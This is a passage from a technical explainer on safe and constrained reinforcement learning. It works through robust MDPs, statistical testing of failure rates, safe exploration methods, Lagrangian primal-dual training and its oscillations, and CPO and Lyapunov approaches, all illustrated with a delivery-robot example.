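| Short | 16.36 | 14.78 |
| Long | 15.68 | 15.07 |

The robust planner takes the long route, while the ordinary planner takes the short one. Compared with the short route, the long route loses 0.68 if the estimates are right and gains 0.29 if the worst case is true.

The robot has become safer, but only as a by-product of protecting its expected reward against errors in the model. A robust MDP does not limit failures. For a single delivery, the short route earns at least 8.50 in expectation and the long route at least 7.76, so the robust planner takes the short route even though it may fail 15% of the time. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) distinguishes several meanings of "safe" in the literature, including consistent performance, which is close to robustness, and staying within safety constraints.

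### Why each action needs its own set

The robust Bellman equation relies on a condition that Iyengar calls *rectangularity*, which means that the probabilities for one state-action pair do not restrict the possible probabilities for any other pair. With two uncertain numbers, such as the robot's two failure probabilities, the possible combinations then form a rectangle.

Iyengar proves that the main results of dynamic programming, for finite and infinite horizons, carry over under rectangularity. The planner can work out the worst case for one state and action at a time. Without it, a bad probability in one state might rule out a bad probability in another, and the planner would have to consider the states together, as it does under a shared limit on cost.

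A rectangular set may include combinations of probabilities that cannot occur. Suppose the two failure probabilities depend on how traffic divides between the routes. The short route's risk reaches 0.15 only when the long route's risk is 0.005, and the long route's risk reaches 0.03 only when the short route's is 0.08. The rectangular set also includes 0.15 and 0.03 together, so a plan based on it is still safe but more cautious than necessary.

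### Keeping a limit in the worst case

To guarantee safety, the designer has to apply the worst case to the cost as well as the reward. With a 5% limit on the failure probability of a single delivery, the best plan at the original estimates takes the short route with probability 4/9. Its risk can reach

$$\tfrac{4}{9}\times 0.15 + \tfrac{5}{9}\times 0.03 \approx 0.083.$$

When the robot takes the short route with probability $x$, it stays within the limit under every possible model only if $0.15x + 0.03(1-x) \le 0.05$, so $x$ can be at most 1/6.

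| Chance of taking the short route | Failure probability at the estimates | Failure probability in the worst case | Reward at the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/9 | 5.0% | 8.3% | 8.40 |
| 1/6 | 2.5% | 5.0% | 8.10 |
| 0 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 7.92 |

If the original estimates were right, allowing for uncertainty reduces the owner's earnings by 0.30 per delivery. Part of that loss comes from the rectangular set. If the risks move in opposite directions, as in the traffic example, the robot can take the short route with probability 0.31 and earn 8.26.

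A tighter limit can rule out every delivery. A limit of 2% would rule out the long route because its risk could be 3%, even though the estimate is 1%. The owner then has to leave the robot at the depot or find out more about the road.

Each limit also needs its own worst case. Suppose the robot keeps delivering until it fails, and the owner limits the total noise it makes. The worst case for noise is the *lowest* failure probability, because a robot that keeps working makes more trips. Subtracting a noise penalty from the reward and solving one robust MDP would use the same model for both the reward and the noise, so it could underestimate the noise.

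### How many test runs does a claim need?

The ranges can come from data. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* uses a history of observations to build a region that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability $1-\beta$, then plans for the worst case within that region. The guarantee is now statistical, and it can fail if a misleading history produces a region that excludes the true parameters, which happens with probability at most $\beta$.

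Suppose the owner wants to show that the long route fails on less than 1% of trips. If the true rate is 1% or more, the chance of $n$ trips in a row without a failure is at most $0.99^n$, which first drops below 5% at $n = 299$. So 299 trips without a failure support the claim with 95% confidence, if the trips are independent and the road doesn't change.

| Claim about the failure rate | Runs needed without a failure, at 95% confidence |
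|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below one in a million | About 3 million |

Testing whether the power plant meets its designer's limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure would take about three billion runs. Evidence for requirements this strict has to come mostly from knowledge of how the system works.

A single failure raises the requirement for the 1% claim from 299 trips to 473. A route also has to be much safer than the claim requires to have a good chance of passing. A route that fails on 0.5% of trips, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trips without a failure.

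A model with many uncertain probabilities needs more data for each one. To be 95% confident that claims about 100 state-action pairs all hold, the designer can require 99.95% confidence in each claim. That raises the number of failure-free runs needed for each pair from 299 to 757, for a total of 75,700.

Testing many policies and keeping the one that passes weakens the evidence. Suppose the owner tests 20 policies that each fail on 1% of trips. The chance that at least one completes 299 trips without a failure is 64%. The owner should therefore test the chosen policy again on new trips.

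Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, face a similar problem when they build a shield from data. They look for a set of states in which an agent can stay for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Their proof requires separate, independent data for each step of the backward calculation, and its confidence level applies only to a set chosen before looking at the data. An agent that keeps updating its shield from one growing dataset meets neither condition. Hashimoto and colleagues present that version as a practical template that needs a further argument to have a guarantee.

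Testing the long route can increase the robot's reward. After 299 trips without a failure, the owner can lower the upper limit of the long route's failure range from 3% to 1%. The robot can then take the short route with probability 2/7 instead of 1/6, which raises its reward at the original estimates from 8.10 to 8.23. But if the long route does fail 1% of the time, there is a 95% chance of at least one failure during the test.

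### Exploring without getting stuck

An agent in an unfamiliar environment also has to decide what to try. The R-MAX algorithm adds a bonus to the reward of actions it hasn't tried often enough, then plans as usual. The proofs that such methods learn efficiently assume *ergodicity*, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy. Under this assumption, a mistake wastes time, but the agent can always go back and try something else.

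In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel argue that most physical systems would break before an agent had explored them properly. For example, a helicopter that crashes while learning to fly cannot take off again. They replace the assumption of ergodicity, that every state can eventually be reached from every other, with a requirement that the agent can probably return to its starting state.

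The agent has a belief $\beta$, a probability distribution over possible models. Suppose it explores with policy $\pi_o$ until someone recalls it at a random time $T$. The policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\beta}\Big[\mathbb{P}\big(\pi_r \text{ reaches home from } s_T \mid \pi_o, P\big)\Big] \ge \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the probability of getting home, so a higher value is safer.

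The return policy has to be the same for every model in the belief. Suppose a robot can enter a basement with two exits. One leads home and the other leads into a pit, and the robot doesn't know which is which. There is a way home in either case, but the robot finds it only half the time.

Averaging the models can hide this kind of risk completely. Suppose instead that the only way out is a lift, which either always works or never works, with equal probability. In the average model, each attempt has a 50% chance of working, so the robot is certain to get out if it keeps trying. In reality, it has a 50% chance of being stuck forever.

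### A safety test that computers can solve

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard. They do this by representing 3SAT, a logic problem known to be NP-hard, as a map. The way home passes through a series of barriers, each with three doors. A door is open only if a certain statement is true, and the same statement can control doors in several places. The agent considers every combination of true and false statements equally likely. It has some chance of getting home only if at least one combination opens a door at every barrier, and deciding whether such a combination exists is 3SAT.

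To avoid this problem, they plan with the average model $\bar P$ but subtract a correction for uncertainty. The correction for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\min\big(0,\; P(s' \mid s,a) - \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\big)\big].$$

The correction term is zero if the agent knows the transition probabilities and negative otherwise. Adding it to the reward at each step gives a lower bound on the probability of getting home.

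Suppose the robot is 95% sure that the lift works. Under the average model, its chance of getting home is 100%, but the true figure is 95%. With the correction, the calculated figure is 90%, or zero if the robot is only 50% sure. In this example, the corrected probability of getting stuck is twice the true one, and Moldovan and Abbeel found the same factor of two in their grid worlds.

The algorithm repeats these steps:

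1. Solve a plain MDP for the return policy with the highest lower bound, and record this bound for every state.
2. Solve a constrained MDP that maximises reward and exploration bonuses while keeping the lower bound on a safe return at $\delta$ or more.
3. Take the safest of the actions that the solution might choose, observe the result and update the belief.

Every plan that passes this stricter test is $\delta$-safe, though the test rejects some safe plans. As printed, the algorithm treats the current state as home each time it makes a new plan, so $\delta$ applies to each plan and not to the whole expedition. Small risks can then add up, as when a robot crosses several roads on red.

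Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover on a map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it could not leave. They measured how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain, expressed as the entropy of its map, fell over 15,000 steps.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
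| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety requirement learned the least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that had to keep a 0.98 chance of return, calculated from the average model, did just as badly. Planning took about 5.9 seconds per step at the 0.98 level and 1.6 seconds without the requirement.

Requiring that the agent be able to return protects its future options, but not the people around it. A robot that hits a cyclist and drives home has satisfied the requirement, so the designer has to limit that kind of harm separately.

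### Why the first step needs prior knowledge

Suppose an agent faces two doors and knows only that one leads to a failure state. If it opens the left door with probability $q$, it fails with probability $q$ when the left door is the dangerous one and $1-q$ when the right door is. At least one of these numbers is 0.5 or more, so no algorithm can guarantee a failure probability below 50%. With ten doors, only one of them safe, no algorithm can guarantee a failure probability below 90%.

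An agent has no experience to learn from before it first acts, and waiting helps only if it knows that waiting is safe. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, therefore assume that the agent starts in states it knows are safe and that nearby states are about equally safe. These assumptions let the agent learn about a place before entering it.

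For the delivery robot, the ranges of failure probabilities are enough. Taking the short route with probability 1/6 satisfies the 5% limit from the very first trip. Other methods start from different kinds of knowledge:

| What the agent knows in advance | What it can guarantee while learning |
|---|---|
| Some safe states, where each action leads, and how quickly safety can change with distance | With high probability, every state it visits is safe |
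| The part of the environment that determines cost | With high probability, the expected cost of every run is within the limit |
| A policy that is already safe | With high probability, the expected cost of every run is within the limit |
| A worst-case way back to familiar states | With high probability, the expected total cost is within the budget |
| A set of plausible models, and a policy that is safe in all of them | With high probability, the expected cost of every run is within the limit |

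Only the guarantee in the top row covers each state the agent visits. The others limit only averages.

### Spreading out from safe ground

In Wachi and Sui's algorithm, SNO-MDP, the agent starts with a model of where each action leads but not of which states are safe or rewarding. It measures safety as it moves and predicts the safety of nearby states with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a margin of error for each prediction. The agent enters a new state only if it can predict with confidence that the state is safe, that it can get there through safe states, and that it can get back.

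For example, suppose a rover must avoid slopes steeper than 29 degrees, a gradient of 0.554, and the gradient is assumed to change by at most 0.08 from one map cell to the next. If measurements show with high confidence that the gradient in the rover's current cell is at most 0.40, every cell up to 1.9 cells away is flat enough. The rover can then move to one of these cells, measure again and extend the safe area. If the ground can change faster than this, for instance at the edge of a cliff, the guarantee no longer holds.

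The computation needed for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements, and each update takes the same small amount of computation. They prove that every state the agent visits is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is now the permitted chance of error. The agent must still know where its actions lead, which states are safe at the start, and how fast safety can change.

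On a 40-by-40 grid of Martian terrain, Murali and colleagues' method took 0.79 seconds of computing time to explore, compared with 10.73 seconds for SNO-MDP. It had no safety violations, while SNO-MDP had one. They also report that their method certified 1,979 safe states, nearly three times SNO-MDP's 674. But the grid has only 1,600 cells, a sixth of them unsafe, and they don't explain how the count can be higher.

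The theorem on reward is also weaker than it first appears. It guarantees a policy within $2\bar\beta/(1-\gamma)$ of the best safe one, where $\bar\beta$ must exceed 0.08 under the settings used in the tests. With the tests' discount factor of 0.99, the theorem allows a loss of more than 16 units of reward. If the highest reward per step is 1, no policy can earn more than 100 in total.

### Starting from a model of the danger or a safe policy

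The designer often understands the dangers better than the task. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) gives the example of a robot arm that overheats if it moves too much. Overheating doesn't depend on where the target is, so the designer can supply a small model of the heating and let the robot learn the rest. The algorithm uses this model to compute a cautious policy that is safe from the start. It then looks for a more rewarding policy in the full environment, and uses that policy only if its expected cost stays within the limit under every model that is still plausible.

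One test problem shows why the algorithm checks the worst case. With probability 0.9, the agent reaches a state where it can earn a reward only by taking an action with a cost of 1. The expected cost must not exceed 0.1, so the agent should take this action on $0.1/0.9 \approx 11.1\%$ of its visits to the state. Suppose the agent knows only that the probability of reaching the state is between 0.8 and 1. An optimistic learner assumes 0.8, takes the action on 12.5% of visits and has a true expected cost of 0.1125, which is over the limit. A cautious learner assumes 1, takes the action on 10% of visits and has a true expected cost of 0.09.

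Simão and colleagues prove that, with probability $1-\delta$, their algorithm stays within the limit on expected cost throughout learning. In two of their three test environments, the cautious policy could not reach the best reward. Another version reached it without violations by gradually tightening the limit until the new policy passed the check. In the third environment, a small grid with a cliff, an optimistic algorithm broke the limit for hundreds of runs.

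DOPE, a 2022 algorithm by Archana Bura and colleagues, requires a safe policy to start from rather than a model of the danger. It follows this policy until its estimates are good enough to prove that another policy is also safe, then switches. It uses optimistic estimates of rewards, which encourage exploration, and pessimistic estimates of costs, which avoid assuming that danger is low.

An agent can also explore while keeping enough budget to return to known states, meaning states where it has tried every action often enough to have accurate estimates. Before each step among unknown states, it calculates the highest cost of returning under any plausible model. If the budget is 10 and returning could cost 6, the agent has to turn back before it has spent more than 4. This method requires an upper limit on costs, a set of plausible models that includes the true one, and a way back that stays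 within budget even in the worst case.

### Checking a policy against sampled models

Finding the worst case among all plausible models is often intractable when states and actions are continuous, as they are for a moving car. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead check the policy against a finite number of randomly drawn models and require its expected cost to stay within a slightly tightened limit in every one. If at least one sampled model is close enough to reality, the true expected cost is within the original limit.

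The number of samples follows from the same calculation as the 299 test runs. If one sample is close to the true model with probability at least $p$, the chance that none of $M$ samples is close is at most $(1-p)^M$. In their theorem,

$$p = \exp\!\Big(-d\big(\tfrac{1}{2}B^2 + \phi\big)\Big).$$

Here $d$ is the number of state dimensions, $B$ limits how far reality can be from the initial model, and $\phi$ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. With $d = 2$, $B = 2$ and $\phi = 3$, a 95% chance of at least one close sample requires about 66,000 samples. With $d = 4$ and the same $B$ and $\phi$, it requires about 1.5 billion. Longer runs also need closer samples, because small errors in the dynamics accumulate. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large, but report that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

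The main theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every run while the agent learns. Learning ends after a finite number of runs with a policy that is nearly optimal among those the agent can reach by gradual changes through safe policies. The agent will not find a better policy if reaching it would require passing through unsafe ones.

In simulations of a pendulum and a cart with a pole, each repeated five times, the method stayed within the limit throughout. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit in both tasks, as the lift example would suggest. Vignola and colleagues also tried the method on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a pile of tyres, making 60 decisions per second. The method improved on the initial policy and stayed within the limit in all three repetitions. But the car used a group of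 neural networks instead of the Gaussian process, so the theorem doesn't cover this test. The test also began with data from earlier real drives, because no policy could have been certified as safe without prior knowledge.

### When violations are limited but still occur

Some papers prove a weaker guarantee than safety throughout learning. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, study an agent that must also estimate the safety limit, like a self-driving car in a country with different traffic laws. They prove that over $T$ runs, the total violation grows at most roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. If the total is exactly $\sqrt{T}$, it rises from 10 after 100 runs to 100 after 10,000, while the average violation per run falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

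In their total, a run that stays well within the limit can also cancel out a violation in another run. Simão and colleagues count only the violations, which prevents this. An owner who reads that a method has "bounded constraint violation" should therefore check which total the bound refers to.

In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) set the stricter goal that the agent should never visit an unsafe state during training. The agent collects experience with a policy that the designer assumes will stay in the safe states, and learns a better policy from that experience. The initial policy can be a hand-written controller or a neural network trained on safe examples. Lim and colleagues point out that such a network may still choose actions that lead outside the safe states, so when they use one, they train only on the stored examples. Safety during training therefore depends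 entirely on the policy or data that the designer supplies, and the learning algorithm improves only the reward.

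## How are constrained problems solved with neural networks, and how well does it work?

The linear program for a constrained MDP has one unknown for every pair of state and action, and it requires every transition probability. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say its computing time grows with the cube of the number of states times the cube of the number of actions. Their test grid has 625 states and four actions, so the program has only 2,500 unknowns. For a robot with four actions and thirty yes-or-no facts in its state, it would have more than four billion, and a robot that steers by camera has too many possible images to list.

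Researchers therefore replace the table of occupancies with a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a probability for each action. The agent tries actions, a second network called a critic estimates the reward that follows, and each update makes better-than-average actions more likely. The difference between an action's value and the policy's average is the action's *advantage*. To include safety, the designer adds a critic for cost and trains the policy on

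$$A(s,a) = A_r(s,a) - \lambda\, A_c(s,a),$$

where $A_r$ and $A_c$ are the advantages for reward and cost, and $\lambda$ is the price of cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this as a fairly small change to the code of standard algorithms. One of these is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update moves the policy. The constrained version is called PPO-Lagrangian.

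### The primal-dual loop

Nobody knows the right price in advance, so the algorithm adjusts it during training:

1. Improve the policy for the reward $r - \lambda_k c$, where $\lambda_k$ is the current price.
2. Run the new policy and estimate its expected cost $C_k$.
3. Raise the price if the cost is over the limit $d$ and lower it otherwise: $\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(C_k - d)\}$.
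4. Repeat.

The loop is called primal-dual because the policy is the primal variable and the multiplier $\lambda$ is the dual variable. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast $\lambda$ changes. Kushwaha and colleagues show that step 3 changes $\lambda$ in a direction that lowers $g(\lambda)$, the upper bound on the reward of any feasible policy.

Suppose the delivery robot makes single deliveries with a 5% limit on failure, the step size is 20 and the price starts at 0.5. Step 1 finds the best route for each price, which is the short one below 12 and the long one above it. For the first 11 rounds the robot takes the short route, and the price rises by $20 \times 0.05 = 1$ each time. The loop then continues like this:

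| Round | Price | Route | Failure probability | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11.5 | Short | 10% | +1.0 |
| 13 | 12.5 | Long | 1% | −0.8 |
| 14 | 11.7 | Short | 10% | +1.0 |
| 15 | 12.7 | Long | 1% | −0.8 |
| 16 | 11.9 | Short | 10% | +1.0 |
| 17 | 12.9 | Long | 1% | −0.8 |
| 18 | 12.1 | Long | 1% | −0.8 |
| 19 | 11.3 | Short | 10% | +1.0 |
| 20 | 12.3 | Long | 1% | −0.8 |

In round 21 the penalty for failure is 11.5 again and the cycle repeats. The robot takes the short route in four rounds out of nine, so the average failure probability is 5% and the average reward is 8.40, as in the constrained optimum. But no single round's policy solves the problem. If the owner stops training at a random moment, there is a 4 in 9 chance that the finished robot fails twice as often as the limit allows. A smaller step size narrows the swings in the penalty, but the robot still switches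 abruptly between routes.

The average comes out right because the price keeps a record of the excess. Adding up the updates over $T$ rounds gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k} (C_k - d) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_T - \lambda_0}{\eta\, T},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting price and $\lambda_T$ the price after $T$ rounds. As long as the price stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks to zero. After 101 rounds the robot's average failure probability is 5.54%, and the extra 0.54 points come entirely from the initial climb.

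In practice the algorithm updates the penalty from observed failures, not failure probabilities, so with a step size of 20 a single failed trip would raise the penalty by 19. The owner could make the changes smaller by reducing the step size to 0.1. But if the penalty starts at zero, it then takes about 2,400 trips to climb to 12, with 240 failures on average, twice as many as the limit would allow. Starting the penalty well above 12 avoids this, since the robot then takes the long route while the penalty falls.

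### Training has no safe place to stop

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same jumping between plans in a monitoring task. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a hub between them. Depending on the multipliers for the two requirements, the best plan usually either stays in one region forever or returns to the hub as often as it can, and both plans break a requirement. The correct multipliers both equal 1, but every plan then scores the same, so they don't determine the correct plan.

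Their main theorem covers the whole sequence of actions instead of any one policy. If the agent keeps updating the Lagrange multipliers while it operates, and always uses a policy that is optimal for their current values, its long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one. The average reward comes within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where $B$ bounds how far any single step can be from its requirement. The theorem assumes that some policy meets every requirement with some margin and that the agent's cost estimates are right on average.

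Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep adjusting the penalty after training. They train one network on many different penalties, given as an extra input, and then let the penalty rise and fall during operation. If the owner repaired the delivery robot for free after each failure, the robot would follow the schedule in the table, with the penalty tracking how far over or under budget it is. In a harder version with four regions, all 100 simulated runs met their requirements. The approach suits an agent that repeats its task many times, but it can't help with a single delivery.

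Another option is to store the policies from training and pick one at random at the start of each run. In the robot example, this reproduces the random choice that takes the short route with probability 4/9. With neural networks, this requires storing many networks, because averaging their parameters does not average their behaviour.

### What zero duality gap promises

The duality gap is the difference between the lowest value of the bound $g(\lambda)$ and the best feasible reward. For the robot both are 8.40, so the gap is zero. If there were a gap, even the best value of $\lambda$ would give a target that no feasible policy can reach. We would normally expect a gap in a problem with curved trade-offs between policies.

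Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the duality gap is zero, even with continuous states and actions, if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets every limit with some margin. The proof again uses the fact that mixing two policies' occupancies mixes their rewards and costs in the same proportion, so the best reward can't fall below the straight line between two achievable points. For example, as the robot's limit rises from 1% to 10%, its best reward rises in a straight line from 7.92 to 9.00.

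A network can only approximate an arbitrary policy. If it can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total error of $\epsilon$ in every state, the value of the dual problem falls short of the best reward by at most

$$\big(B_0 + \lVert\lambda\rVert_1 B\big)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

$B_0$ and $B$ bound the reward and the costs per step, and $\lVert\lambda\rVert_1$ is the sum of the optimal Lagrange multipliers for a slightly stricter version of the problem. For the robot that delivers until it fails, with $\gamma = 0.5$, a multiplier of 4.2 and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives about 0.28, compared with a best value of 15.81. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 2 here but would be 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

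The theorem is about values, so it doesn't guarantee that any policy the loop produces is safe. In the robot's cycle, $g(\lambda)$ stays within 0.04 of 8.40, but the policies that produce it fail on either 10% or 1% of trips. Paternain and colleagues also prove that the loop brings this bound close to the best reward in a limited number of rounds, and they present this as convergence to the optimal solution. Two years later, the same four authors showed that the policies themselves need not converge.

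The convergence result also assumes that the learning algorithm nearly solves the penalised problem for every penalty weight, which nobody can check for a large network. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most networks in use are not flexible enough for the theorem, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of an action. Such a network can't represent "steer left or right of the tree with equal probability", because the mean of those two actions is to steer straight into the tree.

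The duality gap can reappear when transition probabilities are uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which planning for the worst case leaves a positive gap, which disappears when the range of possible probabilities narrows to a single value. The gap can arise because each policy has its own worst-case model, so the worst-case value of a mixture of two policies need not equal the same mixture of their worst-case values.

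In a test by Paternain and colleagues, an agent crossed a grid by one of two bridges and had to avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. Solving for the best policy exactly at each value of the Lagrange multiplier effectively eliminated the duality gap. With only one small policy update per multiplier value, the gap shrank more slowly, but the agent still learned to take the safe bridge. One path was clearly best in this example, so it does not test whether the method can find a mixture.

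### Damping the oscillation

Real networks change gradually instead of jumping to the best route, which causes a different kind of oscillation. Suppose the robot's network takes the short route with probability $x$ and moves this probability a little in each round. The excess cost is $0.09(x - 4/9)$, so the two updates are

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,(1.08 - 0.09\lambda), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \lambda + 0.09\,\eta\,(x - \tfrac{4}{9}),$$

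where $\alpha$ is the step size for the policy. Both stop at $x = 4/9$ and $\lambda = 12$, but they circle this point without settling there. While the price is below 12, $x$ keeps rising. By the time the price reaches 12, $x$ is well above 4/9, so the price keeps climbing, and $x$ then falls too far. In an experiment by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the policy switched about 8,000 runs after the price had passed the point where it should have.

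Engineers know this problem from thermostats and cruise control, and Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel borrowed their solution in 2020. A PID controller combines three responses to an error: one proportional to its current size, one to its accumulated total (the integral) and one to its rate of change (the derivative). The basic price update uses only the accumulated total. Adding a proportional term with strength $K_P$ changes the robot's policy update to

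$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\big(1.08 - 0.09\lambda - 0.0081\,K_P\,(x-\tfrac{4}{9})\big).$$

The new term pulls $x$ towards 4/9 whatever the value of the Lagrange multiplier, as friction slows a pendulum. With suitable step sizes, the robot settles on the right mixture. The derivative term raises the multiplier when cost is rising quickly, before a large excess builds up.

The *augmented Lagrangian* method, which subtracts a multiple of the squared constraint violation from the objective, adds the same damping in this example. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for a harder problem, in which a network learns a separate multiplier for every state. Such a network tends to make the oscillation worse, partly because it can set the multiplier too high for safe states close to hazards. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning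 by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) draws further on control theory, using a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and treats the basic and PID updates as special cases. All the tests were simulations.

Entropy regularisation, a small bonus for randomness, makes the best policy at each price unique. With a bonus of strength $\tau$, the robot's best response to a price is

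$$x = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(0.09\lambda - 1.08)/\tau}},$$

which falls smoothly as the price rises. With $\tau = 0.1$ and the earlier step size of 20, the price settles at about 12.25, where $x$ is exactly 4/9, and the remaining error shrinks by about 40% per round. The owner can now stop training and keep the last policy. With $\tau = 0.01$, the response is so steep that the price settles only if the step size is below 10. In larger problems the bonus also costs some reward, because it pays the agent to randomise in states where it shouldn't.

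Another way to get convergence is to update the penalty weight much more slowly than the policy, as Chen Tessler and colleagues do in RCPO. According to Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, this guarantees convergence to a feasible fixed point. For the delivery robot, slow updates aren't enough without a bonus for randomness. With any weight below 12, its policy ends up always taking the short route, and with any weight above 12, always the long one, so the proof has to assume that ties like the one at 12 don't occur.

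In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) focus on the Lagrange multiplier, which sets how heavily cost is penalised, rather than on the policy. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is linear in the multiplier, so the multiplier that minimises it is zero when cost is under the limit and the highest allowed value when cost is over it. They call this response "bang-bang" and note that an entropy bonus does not remove it. Their method uses numerical search to find a less extreme multiplier.

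An agent can also switch back and forth between policies without any penalty for violating the constraint. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) gives an example with only two policies, "left" and "right", and a permitted failure probability of 0.85. Going left once and right afterwards fails with probability 0.82, so an agent following the "right" policy concludes that left is safe and switches. Always going left fails with probability 0.89, so the agent switches back. It then repeats the mistake because it judges each action as if its old policy would apply afterwards.

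### Staying within the limit at every update

A damped loop can still exceed the limit many times before it settles. Chow and colleagues object that a Lagrangian policy is safe only asymptotically, with little guarantee for the policies used during training. Unsafe policies have real consequences when a physical robot tries them, unlike in a simulator.

Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) in 2017 to control each update directly. CPO uses recent data to predict how a small change in the policy would affect reward and cost. It then chooses the change with the highest predicted reward among those that stay close to the current policy and keep the predicted cost within the limit. A line search then shortens the step if necessary (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026, *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*). Starting from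 the long route, the delivery robot would raise its probability of taking the short route in small steps, stop at 4/9 and stay there.

The theorem behind CPO bounds how far the cost can exceed the limit after one update. But the algorithm uses estimated costs, which can be wrong. Suppose the robot takes the short route two thirds of the time, which gives a failure probability of 7%. A batch of 100 trips has a 29% chance of containing five or fewer failures, in which case the policy appears to be within the 5% limit. The critics and the prediction for the new policy add further errors.

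Chow and colleagues turn the limit on total cost into a separate limit for each state. They start from a policy that is already safe, calculate its expected remaining cost from every state, and spread the unused part of the budget over the remaining steps. The result is a *Lyapunov function* $L(s)$, a term from control theory, where such functions track the energy left in a system. The agent may use any new policy that satisfies

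$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, L(s')\Big] \le L(s)$$

in every state. The expected total cost from the start is then at most $L(s_0)$, which is within the budget.

Suppose the delivery robot makes ten trips with free repair and may fail 0.5 times on average. Always taking the long route uses 0.10 of this budget, which leaves 0.40, or 0.04 per trip. With $k$ trips left, $L = (0.01 + 0.04)\,k = 0.05k$. $L$ falls by 0.05 with each trip, so each trip may add up to 0.05 expected failures, and the robot can take the short route with probability 4/9. A single update is enough to move it from the cautious policy to the constrained optimum.

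With a known model and a table of states, every update of the basic method keeps the policy safe and never lowers its reward. With a suitable regulariser, the policies also converge, but not necessarily to the best policy, because that policy may lie outside the set that the Lyapunov function allows.

The neural-network versions have no such theorem. Chow and colleagues tested them on their 25-by-25 grid, where the agent had to reach a goal while keeping its average number of obstacle hits within a limit of either five or one. They started from a random policy, so the assumption of a safe start did not hold. Once these algorithms had found a safe policy, their policies stayed safe for the rest of training. The Lagrangian methods broke the limits more often, and their results depended heavily on how training started.

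In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) update the policy by combining two directions of change, one that raises reward and one that lowers risk. When the directions conflict, the algorithm removes the part of each that opposes the other. Hao and colleagues prove that each such update improves both reward and risk, and that the policy reaches a low-risk region within a bounded number of updates. These guarantees require exact gradients, which training from samples does not supply, and deterministic dynamics. They also require that some change to the policy can improve both reward and risk. The delivery robot has only one probability to adjust, so its two directions are exact opposites, and removing the opposing parts leaves no update to make.

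In an emergency-braking problem, their algorithm stayed feasible from every state they tested, and its performance fell short by 1.05% on average. On four harder control tasks, it kept violations low but did not eliminate them.

The theorems cover different periods:

| Method | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual loop | The average over all rounds approaches the limit; single policies can break it | No guarantee for the last policy |
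| PID price updates | Smaller swings in experiments | Evidence from experiments only |
| RCPO | No guarantee | Within the limit, if training converges |
| CPO | Bounded excess after each update, with exact estimates | The same bound applies |
| Lyapunov method, known model | Within the limit at every update, from a safe start | Within the limit |
| Lyapunov method, networks | Evidence from experiments only | Evidence from experiments only |
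| Cone-constrained updates | Each conflicting update lowers risk, with exact gradients | Low risk after a bounded number of updates |

None of these theorems guarantees that a network trained from samples stays within its limit at every update. The exploration methods that come closer to this guarantee usually start with a safe policy or a model of the danger.

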